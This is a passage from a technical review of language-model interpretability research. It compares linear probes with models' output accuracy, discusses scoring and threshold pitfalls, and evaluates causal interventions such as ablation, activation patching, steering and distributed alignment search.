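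Villuri and colleagues then fitted a single threshold on 29 structures and applied it to the thirtieth, repeating this with each structure held out in turn. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%, which accounts for 31.0 of the 39.8 points between the model and the probe. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and required no labelled answers, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid. Four worked examples in the prompt also raised accuracy to about 81%. They moved the average margin to almost exactly the switching point but changed the ranking of the conclusions much less.

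They distinguish three situations in which a model's answers are no better than guessing:

| AUC of the output margin | AUC of the probe | Diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | misplaced threshold | shift the threshold |
| near 0.5 | high | answer present in the hidden states but lost before the output | requires access to the hidden states |
| near 0.5 | near 0.5 | no answer that a linear probe can detect | none from reading hidden states linearly |

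The probe added little to the margin in the larger models. Its AUC exceeded the margin's by 0.076 in the 0.6B model, 0.010 in the 4B model and 0.008 in the 8B model. This small advantage was still useful in the 4B model, where the probe gave the right verdict on 63.4% of the 82 questions that the model got wrong.

Moving the decision threshold does not fix every failure. When the prompt asked for "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it did not, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options. The margin separated the two cases almost perfectly but in the wrong direction, so moving the threshold left accuracy at about 50%.

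Part of the probe's success came from the conclusions alone. A probe reached an AUC of 0.817 without the premises, compared with 0.962 with them. When the edit was a negation, the AUC from the conclusion alone was 0.933. When the edit swapped two roles in the same sentence, it was only 0.592, compared with 0.915 with the premises, so the probe must have depended on the logic in those cases. Villuri and colleagues caution that their tasks are synthetic and their models have at most eight billion parameters.

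*Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) tests for the second situation directly by checking whether a probe can read the answer from directions at right angles to all four options' rows in the output matrix. At the final layer, information in those directions cannot affect the options' scores, so no adjustment of the scores could recover it.

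### Scores that misread the model

A gap can also arise because the scoring method underestimates the model. Villuri and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B scored 84.8% when it could write freely and 94.3% when they compared only YES and NO. Neither word appeared in 113 of its 1,200 written replies. A researcher who compared a probe's accuracy with the 84.8% would find a gap largely due to replies that the marking rule could not classify.

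Comparing only the probabilities of the permitted answers can also fail, as Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Scoring the Wrong Question*. They gave a model a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would get it right. The permitted answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, but the quoted question ended with its own instruction to reply with A, B, C or D, and Qwen3 models usually began with a letter. In one case, the model's full reply was "A" followed by "50" on the next line. The scoring program looked only at the first token, where the five numbers together had a probability of about five in a trillion. It rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1 and returned a forecast that looked normal.

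Averaged over three Qwen3 models, these forecasts had an AUC of 0.493 for whether the reader answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. Guo and colleagues then started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", so that a number had to come next. The AUC rose to 0.615 with no change to the model. They recommend reporting the total probability the model assigns to the first tokens of the permitted answers, which can be computed without an answer key.

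A low total probability for the expected replies is a warning, but the ranking may still be useful. Guo and colleagues also studied P(True), a common confidence measure defined as the probability that a model will reply "True" when shown an answer. In one widely used software package, the Qwen3 models would have replied with an option letter instead. The default score was no better than chance on MMLU and worse than chance on the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA. Dividing the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False" raised the AUC to 0.660 on MMLU and 0.860 on TriviaQA, even though both words remained extremely unlikely. The same rescaling did not improve the forecasts.

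Park and colleagues' answer prefix reduces this risk. The total probability of the option symbols after the prefix would show whether it worked for every model.

### What a probe can learn from labelled examples

A probe trained on correctness labels can learn what correct answers tend to look like. When Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them, probes seemed to predict whether the written conclusion was correct. But a baseline using ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted this better. For the 4B model under strict marking, the baseline had an AUC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments, which can be detected without the hidden states.

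The marking method also affected the result. A keyword-matching rule counted 15.7% of the conclusions as strictly correct, while two language model judges accepted only 5.5%. With the keyword labels, the ten features and the probe performed about equally well (0.870 and 0.856). Keyword matching depends partly on an answer's surface form, so a probe can predict those labels by detecting that form.

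*Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested whether a model's own hidden states are needed to predict if it will answer correctly. On complete test sets of mathematics questions, probes on another model's hidden states or on text embeddings did as well as probes on the model's own hidden states. On factual questions, the model's own states gave a small advantage over text embeddings. If different models tend to get the same questions right, a probe can do well by recognising easy questions.

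Visible text does not explain every result. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) built a baseline from 200 word features and the lengths of the question and answer. This baseline was only slightly better than chance at predicting whether a model would change its answer (AUC 0.564) or whether the second answer would be correct (AUC 0.585).

Regularities in a dataset can also make a probe look more general than it is. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis et al., 2025) repeated a 2023 experiment in which Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to detect true statements from hidden states. Many of the false statements came from templates with a random wrong entry, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". The paper reproduced the original results, but the best accuracy was only 64% on sentences written by OPT-6.7B, an older language model.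 A better threshold raised this to about 73%, so a probe applied to new data can have a misplaced threshold, just as a model can.

Park and colleagues retrained their probes on as little as 10% of the data, and KAPPA still improved on the unchanged model in every setting they tested. A probe would have difficulty learning many separate regularities from so few examples, but it could easily learn to prefer cautious options, which might be enough to produce the improvement on TruthfulQA and BBQ. Park and colleagues don't compare their probes with a text-only classifier, which would be the most useful additional test of their largest gaps.

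### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

The best evidence for unused knowledge comes from factual questions without answer options. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe. The paper calls knowledge hidden if a score based on the model's internal states ranks answers better than any score based on its outputs.

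One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same code. Gemma 2 9B produced or received six candidate answers, of which "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" are correct, so there are 2 × 4 = 8 pairs:

| Score | Pairs in the right order | Top answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | 3 of 8 | BMW |
| The same, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 | BMW |
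| P(True) | 5 of 8 | BMW Group and Volvo Buses tied |
| Probe on the hidden state | 8 of 8 | Volvo Buses |

Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers per question from each model. The probe beat the best output score in all 12 combinations of model and topic. Its relative advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

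A constant bias towards YES or "True" cannot produce this result, because the measure depends only on the order of answers within a question, and adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change that order. This makes the finding harder to explain away than a gap in accuracy.

For 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. The correct answers in the probe's training data were those to which the model assigned the highest probability, so a probe that had only learned to favor likely answers would have tended to rank the correct answer lower on these questions.

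The definition covers all possible output scores, but the experiment tests only three. P(True) was the best of them, and Guo and colleagues' results show how much its quality can depend on the prompt and on rescaling. The probe also trained on the same four topics as the test questions, so it could have learned which kinds of names make plausible spouses or authors. Training a text-embedding model on the same pairs would test this.

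The practical benefit was modest. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7% on average. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the samples.

### Splitting a gap into parts

Here is how these tests could divide a 20-point gap on a benchmark with 2,000 test questions. The numbers are invented.

| Measurement | Accuracy | Increase | Likely source of the increase |
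|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score as first reported | 60% | | |
| Same model, with unreadable replies scored properly | 64% | 4 | scoring method |
| With a fitted constant for each kind of option | 72% | 8 | correctable bias |
| With a text-only classifier added | 75% | 3 | regularities in the benchmark |
| Probe, with the layer chosen on validation data | 78% | 3 | possibly unused knowledge |
| Probe, with the layer chosen on the test questions | 80% | 2 | favourable choice of layer |

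Only three of the 20 points might reflect knowledge that the model represents but doesn't use. If exactly one of the last two methods before the layer effect is right on 10% of the questions, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 0.7 points, so a three-point difference would be clearly above zero.

The order of the steps affects how many points each one accounts for. A text-only classifier could also learn that cautious options are often correct, so if it came before the fitted constants, it would account for some of their eight points. Some of the three remaining points could come from regularities that the text-only classifier was too simple to find.

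### When the model reasons in writing first

A probe at the end of the prompt reads the hidden state before the model has written any reasoning. If the model is allowed to reason before it answers, its generation accuracy can therefore approach or exceed the probe's accuracy.

Villuri and colleagues show the effect in Qwen3-0.6B, whose accuracy on the logic questions rose from 50.0% to 90.2% with up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. The probe on the hidden states from before any reasoning had scored 89.8%, so the gap between probe and generation accuracy fell from 39.8 points to −0.4. Accuracy with reasoning was also well above the 81.0% reached with the fitted threshold, so reasoning may have added new computation as well as correcting the bias.

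The reversal is far larger on GSM8k. Qwen2.5 7B chose the right option 47.8% of the time, and its answer-key probe reached 50.3%. When the model wrote its own answers to the same kind of question without options, it was right 91.6% of the time. The format and marking also changed, but this is unlikely to explain the 41-point gap between the probe and the written answers. The solution to a multi-step problem mostly did not exist, at least in linear form, when the probe read the hidden state.

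*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) includes a reasoning model among its five to test whether written reasoning closes the gap. Its probes compare two versions of a problem that differ only in whether an earlier step contains an error, so the probes cannot succeed by recognising hard problems.

By the end of the reasoning, the text often states the answer, so a classifier that reads only the text could find it too. A probe applied at that point would have to be more accurate than this classifier to provide evidence of hidden knowledge.

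### What a positive, zero or negative gap supports

When probe accuracy exceeds generation accuracy, a linear probe trained on labelled examples can get more correct answers from the hidden states than one scoring method gets from the output. This is a good reason to try a different prompt, fit the thresholds or let the model reason. To claim that the model encodes information that its output doesn't express, a researcher also has to show that the probe beats both the model's corrected output scores and a text-only classifier trained on the same labels.

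A gap of zero means that the probe and the model are equally accurate. They may agree on nearly every question, as Llama and its probe do on MMLU STEM, or they may get quite different questions right, so researchers should report agreement alongside the gap. Even complete agreement would not show that the model uses the probe's directions.

A negative gap means that the probe missed information the model used to answer correctly. On GSM8k, Qwen3 14B scored 6.9 points higher than its probe without any change to the scoring method. The probe may have read too early a layer or had too few training examples, or the model may have represented the answer in a nonlinear form.

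"Decoding efficiency" therefore describes one possible cause of a positive gap. Comparing it between two models is only fair if both are scored and corrected for bias in the same way and have the same opportunity to reason. Otherwise, a model could appear inefficient because its replies are hard to score, or because it rarely chooses "undetermined".

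## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A model can agree with its answer-key probe on every question without using the directions the probe reads. To find out whether it uses them, a researcher has to change the hidden state during a run and see what happens to the answer. In the question about the planet closest to the Sun, where the correct option is B, there are three claims to tell apart:

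- Presence: a probe can read B from the hidden state.
- Influence: changing the hidden state along the probe's directions can change the model's answer, for example from B to C.
- Reliance: in an ordinary run, the model gets B from those directions.

Probe accuracy is evidence only that the model's activations contain the information. Even if changing the activations along the probe's directions changes the output, the model may not rely on those directions for ordinary prompts, because later layers may be responding to values that such prompts never produce.

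### Four interventions on one question

Ablation removes part of the hidden state. If the columns of *Q* are an orthonormal basis of the readout subspace, the researcher replaces *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*

and lets the model finish the run. If the model relies on these directions, it should lose its preference for B, and over many such questions its accuracy should fall towards 25%. Replacing the component with its average over many questions, instead of with zero, keeps any constant signal that later layers need.

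Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run into another. The researcher runs the question once with Mercury as option B and once with Mercury and Mars swapped, so that the answer is C. Copying the second run's hidden state *s* into the first run at the final colon tests whether the state at that token and layer influences the letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues did this with whole hidden states, which cannot show which of the 4,096 dimensions matter. To test the readout subspace, the researcher copies only the component inside it:

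*h*′ = *h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h* + *QQ*ᵀ*s*

Steering adds a chosen vector to the hidden state, *h*′ = *h* + α*v*. Here *v* could be the probe's weight vector for C minus its weight vector for B. If the model switches to C as α grows, and random vectors of the same length have no such effect, the direction influences the answer. Cho and colleagues steered models by adding their correctness probe's weight vector at every token during generation. They conclude that the direction helps produce the output, but that steering cannot show how many dimensions the mechanism occupies. KAPPA, which writes the answer-key probe's scores into the hidden state, is steering with a different vector for each question.

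Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the subspace from its effect on the model, as *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) sets out:

1. Collect pairs of runs with different answers, such as B and C.
2. Start with a random subspace of a chosen size, and swap the component inside it from the C run into the B run.
3. Adjust the subspace, with the model's weights fixed, until the swap makes the model answer C as reliably as possible.
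4. Test the learned subspace on new pairs.

*CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of such methods, compares probe directions and DAS directions in the same intervention. Probe directions are trained to predict a label, while DAS directions are trained to change the model's output.

| Method | Change to the hidden state | Expected result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | remove the readout component | the model no longer favours B | reliance, if the controls hold |
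| Patching | copy a component from the run where the answer is C | C | influence of that component |
| Steering | add a vector pointing towards C | C | influence of that direction |
| DAS | swap a learned subspace | C | influence of a subspace, which may differ from the probe's |

### A probe at right angles to the damaging directions

Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, compared a probe with a causal method, distributed alignment search (DAS), at the same layer. They asked models questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?" (the answer is 99). The main tests used layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, whose hidden states have 2,304 dimensions. The probe predicted the day of the year as a point on a circle, so that 31 December lies next to 1 January, and explained 98% of the variance. Removing the probe's directions lowered accuracy on the duration questions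 by only 0.6 points. Removing a four-dimensional subspace found with DAS lowered it from 42% to 0%.

Their version of DAS does not swap anything between runs. It searches for the directions whose removal does the most damage to the correct answers. (The main text describes the training objective the other way round, but a supplement calls it "ablation-maximising", which fits the results.)

The readout–mediator angle is the average principal angle between the probe's subspace and the mediator, the subspace the computation depends on. The baseline is the angle between random subspaces. If these have *k* dimensions in a *d*-dimensional space, the squared cosines of their principal angles average *k*/*d*. With four dimensions out of 2,304, the baseline is arccos √(4/2,304), or 87.6 degrees. The measured angle was 87.9 degrees, so the probe's directions were no closer to the mediator than random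 directions would be.

Fadnavis and colleagues argue that this is to be expected. The probe is used to find directions along which the hidden states vary with the date, and these depend on the data. The causal search is used to find directions to which the output is sensitive, and these depend on the later layers. The two sets of directions need not coincide.

They also removed other four-dimensional subspaces at the same layer:

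| Directions removed | Fall in accuracy (points) | Average angle to the DAS subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.04 | 87.6° |
| Date probe | 0.6 | 87.9° |
| Directions of steepest change in the loss | 5 to 6 | 85.3° |
| Top four principal components | 18.5 | 86.7° |
| DAS | 42.0 | 0° |

The principal components lie within one degree of the random baseline, yet removing them reduced the model's correct answers by almost half. An angle close to the baseline therefore doesn't show that a subspace has no effect. Removing these components has a large effect because the hidden states vary so much along them. Fadnavis and colleagues derive a bound that links the angle to the effect of ablation, but it assumes equal variance in every direction, which is far from true here.

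The contrast between DAS and random subspaces appeared in three other models:

| Model | Unchanged | DAS subspace removed | Random subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44% | 0% | 43.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 42% | 0% | 42.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51% | 0% | 51.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51% | 6% | 51.0% |

Two other tasks in Gemma 2 2B gave similar results. For single-digit addition, removing the probe's directions had no effect, while removing the DAS subspace lowered accuracy by 68 points. For movement along a number line, removing the probe's directions raised accuracy by 6 points, while removing the DAS subspace lowered it by 20. The angle was about 88 degrees in both tasks.

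Fadnavis and colleagues traced the attention heads to explain how the model computes durations. Many heads linked dates about one or two months (30 or 61 days) apart. Switching off any one of these heads had no effect, but switching off the top ten lowered performance by 17.2 points. Later in the model, the perceptrons in layers 18 and 19 mostly wrote calendar position into the residual stream, while those in layers 20 to 25 wrote more along the DAS directions. Fadnavis and colleagues interpret this change as a conversion from date to duration.

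This study is weaker evidence about benchmark readouts than its figures make it seem, because the probe reads a date already in the question. Even in an untrained Pythia 1.4B, a date probe explained 95.6% of the variance. An answer-key probe reads the answer instead, so a probe trained to predict "99" would be a closer test.

Output directions can overlap much more with causal ones. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) used DAS to learn 22-dimensional subspaces for arithmetic at the token where the model answers. Nine directions separate the ten output digits, and the subspace learned for addition overlapped with them about 42 times as much as a random subspace would. Subspaces built from principal components without causal training reached about 23 times, so the training accounts for only part of the overlap. About a tenth of each learned subspace lay along the digit directions.

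Causal interventions can also detect an answer at an earlier layer than a probe can. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. Interventions showed the answer emerging at the final token by layer 18, but a probe for circular structure could not reliably read it there until layers 22 to 25. A researcher who ablated only what the probe found would have missed the earlier layers where the answer emerged.

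Fadnavis and colleagues also tested whether two models share a causal subspace. They removed the DAS subspace from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and tried to restore its accuracy with rotated values from Gemma 2 2B. This recovered 2.9% of the lost accuracy, compared with 0.7% when they shuffled the dates, a difference well within chance (*p* = 0.36). This result gives no evidence that the models share coordinates for this task, though a rotation may be too simple a map between them.

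### Relations that models encode but do not report

*Decodable but Not Actionable* (August 2026) tests in stages whether information can be decoded from a model and whether the model uses it. Its inputs are engineering sketches written as text, with a list of shapes and their measurements. The first stage trains a probe to identify the relation between two shapes, such as parallel or tangent, from eight options. A second probe predicts whether the whole sketch has too few constraints, too many or just enough. The model then has to name the relation itself, and the study counts the option whose first token has the highest probability as its answer. The last stages try to alter the result by patching, steering and fine-tuning.

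The table gives macro-F1 on 2,000 held-out pairs of shapes, where guessing scores 0.125. The study fine-tuned three of the eight models, using 400 labelled pairs:

| Model | Probe | Model's own choice | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.683 | 0.095 | |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.699 | 0.072 | |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.691 | 0.089 | 0.637 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.709 | 0.257 | |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.725 | 0.344 | |
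| Mistral 7B | 0.714 | 0.028 | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.716 | 0.141 | 0.680 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.716 | 0.129 | 0.699 |

Mistral chose "coincident" for 99.8% of the pairs. Correcting each model's bias towards certain labels raised the scores to between 0.142 and 0.380, which still left a gap of at least 0.345. The probes also scored 0.174 to 0.220 higher than probes on untrained models, so training made the relations easier to read. For the state of the whole sketch, the advantage over untrained models was only about 0.05.

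For steering, the study added the average difference between hidden states for "parallel" and "no constraint" to the states of unconstrained pairs. At the highest strength, this changed 0% to 7.0% of the answers to "parallel", depending on the model and layer, while random directions changed 0.5% to 8.2%. The direction that separates the two relations therefore had no clear effect on the answer.

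The patching results look more positive, but they measure only the probe's predictions. The study added noise to one shape's input, which changed the probe's prediction, and then restored the shape's original hidden state at a later point. Restoring it at layer 4 brought back 75% to 84% of the original predictions. This shows that information about the shape reaches the probe, but the experiment does not test whether that information influences the model's answer.

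Steering may have failed because several of these models do no better than guessing when they name relations, so there may be little working behaviour to steer. A model that scores 75% on MMLU must use some information about the right answer, but it is unknown whether the probe reads the same information. Fine-tuning does not settle the question for the sketches either, because it can change both the hidden states and how the model uses them, according to the study.

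### When ablation changes nothing

Removing a probe's directions may leave the model's answers intact because the same information is present elsewhere. In a minimal example from *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), a hidden state contains a yes-or-no value *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Ablation leaves (0, *y*). The old probe fails, but a new probe can read *y* from the second copy. If the model reads the second copy, its answers don't change, even though they depend entirely on *y*.

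Jiang checked for this by training a new probe after each ablation. Most of the models were small sequence models that tracked simple quantities, such as whether a string contains an odd number of ones or how many brackets are open. After one direction was removed, the new probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs, so a null result doesn't show that the model didn't need the information. On the bracket task, removing one direction lowered the model's accuracy by almost a third, but a new probe could still read the number of open brackets perfectly, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show that the information is gone.

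Jiang instead keeps removing each new probe's direction until no linear probe beats chance. Removing all these directions lowered two pretrained models' accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing random subspaces with the same number of dimensions lowered it by less than 3%. Most of the models' accuracy on the task therefore depended on representations that had seemed unimportant. However, random controls with the same number of dimensions may remove far less of the hidden state, a problem that *DecodeShare* avoided by matching the amount removed. Linear removal can also leave information in nonlinear form. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal methods, notes that nonlinear erasure tends to work better than linear erasure.

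A direction can also have so little variance that removing it barely changes the hidden state. Jiang treats a single-direction ablation as uninterpretable unless the direction holds at least three times as much of the state as a random one. Fadnavis and colleagues' date probe would fail this check. Its four directions held about 3% of the hidden state's length, compared with 4% for random directions and 19% for the DAS subspace. Their null result therefore shows that the model doesn't need those four directions, but the model may still use the date information the probe detects. Usama and Chang's claim that correctness information is "epiphenomenal" likewise requires evidence that a new probe can't find that information after the ablation.

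### When ablation destroys performance

A large effect can mislead too, because an intervention may put the model in a state that no prompt would produce. Later layers were not trained on such states, so their output may be poor evidence of how the model normally works.

The DAS result for dates shows signs of this. Removing the four directions raised the loss on the correct answer by 69, which means its probability fell by a factor of about 10³⁰. A model that had lost only the date information would presumably still output a plausible number of days. A uniform distribution over Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of only about 12.5. The ablated model's first token was never a number, so the 0% accuracy doesn't show that the model did the calculation incorrectly.

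However, the damage was fairly specific. Removing the same subspace left accuracy at 100% on 160 addition and counting questions. On 80 questions about taking items away, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 27.5%, and 15% of predictions changed in a small set of ordinary sentence completions. Repeated searches also found similar subspaces, between 12 and 34 degrees apart. The directions clearly matter for the date prompts, but instead of the duration itself, they may encode that a number should come next in this kind of sentence. Questions that use the same wording but need no calculation would help separate these explanations.

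Jiang cites a related problem that Makelov and colleagues identified in 2024. Swapping a subspace can change the output as if a feature had changed, but through a pathway that is inactive in normal runs. The experiment then shows that the subspace can influence the output, but not that the model normally relies on it.

DAS can search many possible subspaces for one that works, so it also needs its own controls. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used DAS to find a direction linking a year to the tense of the model's reply. It compared the direction with a random one, repeated the DAS training on a model with random weights, and tested the direction on prompts with other kinds of numbers and wording. The random-weight test is particularly useful because it shows how much the search can achieve when there is no learned mechanism to find.

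### What would show that a benchmark uses its readout

In their abstract, Kim and Lee describe training probes and comparing them, but mention no ablation. Their results are evidence about what information is present in the hidden states and how the probes' readouts are arranged. Showing that a model uses one region of its hidden space for MMLU and another for MedQA would require an intervention, such as ablation.

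*H-Probes* (2026), a study of hierarchical structure, offers a template. It takes the questions a model answered correctly, removes the probe's subspace on every forward pass and generates the answers again. It also replays the original answer with the subspace removed and measures how its scores change, which can reveal an effect too small to alter the answer. For two benchmarks, the steps would be:

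1. Extract both readout subspaces at the same token and layer, using training questions only.
2. On test questions, replace the component inside the MMLU readout with its average over many questions.
3. Train a new answer-key probe on the altered states. If it still works, remove its directions as well, and repeat until it falls to chance.
4. Measure accuracy on both benchmarks, and compare it with the effect of random subspaces that hold as much variance.
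5. Repeat with the MedQA readout.

| After removing the MMLU readout | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy falls, MedQA accuracy does not | MMLU answers depend on directions that MedQA answers do not need |
| Both fall | the benchmarks depend on common directions, or the removal caused general damage |
| Neither falls, and a new probe still works | no conclusion, because the information is still there |
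| Neither falls, and a new probe is at chance | the model does not need linear answer information at that token and layer |

Measuring the angle between the readouts cannot replace this experiment. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* removed subspaces for different kinds of refusal in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Removing the subspace for one kind of refusal often changed the other kinds about as much as that one, and some pairs strongly affected each other even though their subspaces overlapped little. In some pairs, removing the first kind's subspace changed the second kind, but removing the second's hardly changed the first. The MMLU and MedQA readouts could therefore be nearly orthogonal and still fail together.

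The result of an ablation also depends on the layer. After an early ablation, the model may recover because later attention layers can retrieve information about the question from other tokens. The model can't recover this way after an ablation at the last layer, but the readout at that layer may consist largely of directions that encode the answer letter. Removing those would stop the model from producing "B" regardless of what it knew about Mercury. To check for this, the researcher could have the model answer with the planet's name. If it still answered "Mercury", the ablation would have removed the letter but not the knowledge.

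Patching the readout would add evidence that it influences the model's answer. The researcher would copy only the readout's three-dimensional component from a question whose answer is C into one whose answer is B. Wong and colleagues' replacements at two different tokens showed that a readout the model uses at one token may be an unused copy at another. Any claim that a benchmark uses a region of the hidden space therefore has to specify the token and layer.
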